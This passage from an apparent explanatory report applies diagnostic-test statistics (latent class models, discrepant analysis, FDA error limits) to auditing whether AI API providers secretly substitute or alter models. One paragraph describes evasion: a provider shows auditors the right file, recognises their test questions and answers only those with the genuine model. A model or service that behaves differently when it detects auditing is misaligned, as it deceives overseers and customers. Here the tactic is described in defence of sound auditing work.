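These counts come from powers of 80% for A and 60% for B, false-alarm rates of 10% for both, and substitutes at 10% of official hosts and 50% of resellers. If the analyst assumes that each check flags substitutes more often than honest services, these are the only values that fit the counts, so the analyst can work them out without knowing whether any given service is honest.

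The method also assumes that the checks make their errors independently. Among honest services, a false alarm from A must not make a false alarm from B more likely, and the same must hold for missed substitutes. Two behavioural checks can easily violate this assumption, because a hidden system prompt may cause false alarms in both.

Suppose that half of each check's false alarms come from such prompts, which always trigger both checks, and that everything else stays the same. Each check's false-alarm rate is still 10%, but the analysis would now estimate it at 1.5% for A and 3.9% for B. It would also estimate the share of substitutes among official hosts at 20% instead of 10%, because it would count many honest services with hidden prompts as substitutes. These wrong values would fit the new counts perfectly, so the analyst would have no warning.

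Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, measured this problem with simulated patients. Each data set had 500 patients and results from five tests. One test was modelled on a laboratory culture, which tries to grow the microbe, and four on blood tests for antibodies. In one scenario, the blood tests tended to miss the same infected patients. The team estimated the culture's specificity, the proportion of uninfected patients who correctly test negative. The 95% interval contained the true value in only 8% of 1,000 simulations when the analysis assumed independence, compared with 97% when it allowed for the shared errors.

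Treating the culture as perfect was even worse, because the analysis then attributed the culture's errors to the blood tests. The team recommends allowing for shared errors even when researchers aren't sure there are any, since doing so usually reduces precision only slightly.

It can be hard to tell which version of the analysis is right. Keddie's team also reanalysed test results from 320 patients in Thailand for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. The estimated specificity of one blood test ranged from 88% to 98%, depending on the assumptions. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the US, warns that different statistical models can fit the data equally well but give very different estimates, and it recommends reporting results from several of them.

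An auditor can reduce shared errors by combining checks that fail for different reasons, such as a weight check and a behavioural check rather than two behavioural checks. But latent-class analysis assumes that both checks detect the same true condition of each service. A service with the right file and a new system prompt meets the same-file claim but may fail the same-outputs claim. Applying the method to those two claims would therefore produce meaningless error rates.

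### Why retesting only the disagreements misleads

The FDA advises against calculating the accuracy of two tests by investigating only the cases where they disagree, a method statisticians call discrepant analysis. Its guidance gives an example in which 220 patients take both a new test and an older, imperfect one.

| | Old test positive | Old test negative |
|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 40 | 5 |
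| New test negative | 4 | 171 |

The tests agree on 211 patients, or 95.9%. A laboratory then retests the other nine with the best available method and finds that the new test was right about eight. If it corrects the old test's results for those eight, agreement rises to 99.5%, and the new test seems to have detected 45 of 46 people with the disease.

The laboratory assumed that the tests are right whenever they agree. In the example, both tests missed six people who had the disease, and both wrongly gave one healthy person a positive result. The new test detected 44 of the 51 people with the disease, or 86%, but the laboratory's assumption puts the figure at 98%.

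Retesting only the disagreements can't lower the agreement rate, because it can't turn an agreement into a disagreement. The FDA points out that even a coin flip in place of the retest would raise the rate. In this example, a coin flip would settle about half of the nine disagreements in the new test's favour and raise agreement to about 98%.

Auditors of AI services can easily make the mistake of investigating only the cases where the two checks disagree. A provider that serves customers a different model will pass both checks if it shows auditors the right file, recognises their test questions and answers those with the right model. The auditors will never examine that provider, so they will overestimate how reliable both checks are.

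The remedy is to investigate a random sample of the agreements too. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* develops a way to estimate error rates from such a sample without assuming that the tests err independently. If the laboratory in the FDA's example retested a random third of the 171 patients who were negative on both tests, it would find, on average, two of the six missed cases. Multiplying by three would then give the right total.

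Current medical studies differ in how they report agreement after retesting samples on which two methods disagreed. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes retesting these samples but leaving the main agreement figures unchanged. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that agreement on positive results "improved to 95.3%" after retesting, although 34 of the 62 disagreements remained unresolved.

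An auditor can still use the procedure at the start of this section to explain a particular disagreement. But counting how often each check was right in such cases doesn't give either check's error rate.

### Separate limits for the two errors

Knowing a test's error rates isn't enough to decide how many errors are acceptable, because one kind of error may do more harm than the other. Laboratories that test whether an antibiotic works against a patient's bacteria set a separate limit for each kind of error. A false report of resistance may lead the doctor to avoid a drug that would have worked, while a false report of susceptibility may lead the doctor to choose a drug that doesn't work, which is usually more dangerous.

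The FDA's *Class II Special Controls Guidance Document* (2009) calls a false report of resistance a major discrepancy and a failure to detect resistance, the more dangerous error, a very major discrepancy. A new testing device should wrongly report resistance for less than 3% of susceptible strains. For missed resistance, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate must have an upper end below 7.5% and a lower end below 1.5%, so the number of misses allowed depends on how many resistant strains the manufacturer tests.

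| Resistant strains tested | Misses allowed |
|---|---|
| 48 | 0 |
| 72 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 |
| 200 | 7 |
| 500 | 13 |

A device that made no mistakes on 20 resistant strains would not qualify, because its true miss rate could still be as high as 17%.

A test can agree with the reference method on most samples and still miss most of the dangerous ones. *Silent Colistin Resistance by VITEK 2 Compact Versus Broth Microdilution* compared an automated system with the reference method for the antibiotic colistin. The two methods agreed on 85.8% of isolates, but the automated system reported 56.1% of the resistant ones as susceptible. For example, suppose 250 of 1,000 isolates are resistant, and a test misses 140 of them but makes no other mistakes. It misses 56% of the resistant isolates but still agrees with the reference method on 86% of all isolates.

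A hospital that approves AI models can set limits in the same way. Approving a service whose model has changed harmfully is more dangerous than rejecting one that is fine. The hospital could require a check to reject less than 3% of honest services and to meet the FDA's stricter standard for missed changes. It would then have to test the check on at least 48 services with known harmful changes, and the check would have to catch all of them.

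The check in *API-TAIL* would miss two thirds of the substitutions in its hardest short-reply setting, far too many to meet this standard. Fang and colleagues used questions about obscure facts and detected all 155 substitutions they tried, which puts the upper limit on the miss rate at about 2.4% if the trials were independent. But those trials replaced one model with another, so the hospital would need to test separately whether this check would detect a harmful fine-tune.

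The hospital could also require a service to pass both A and B. At the error rates in the invented example, A alone would approve 20% of substitutes and reject 10% of honest services. If the two checks' errors are independent, requiring both would approve 8% of substitutes and reject 19% of honest services. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad approval would do and how easily the hospital could find another provider.

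The FDA's numbers are only a starting point. *Clinical considerations on antimicrobial resistance potential of complex microbiological samples* notes that such standards were designed for comparing one test of visible traits with another, and that comparisons between genes and traits can vary more. A hospital comparing a model's weights with its behaviour would have a similar reason to choose its own limits.

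Which error is more dangerous also depends on who is using the check. When a licensor is deciding whether to accuse a company of copying a model, a false match could damage an innocent company, as Ko's accusation threatened to do. If the licensor misses a copy, it can often wait for better evidence. It should therefore set the stricter limit on false matches.
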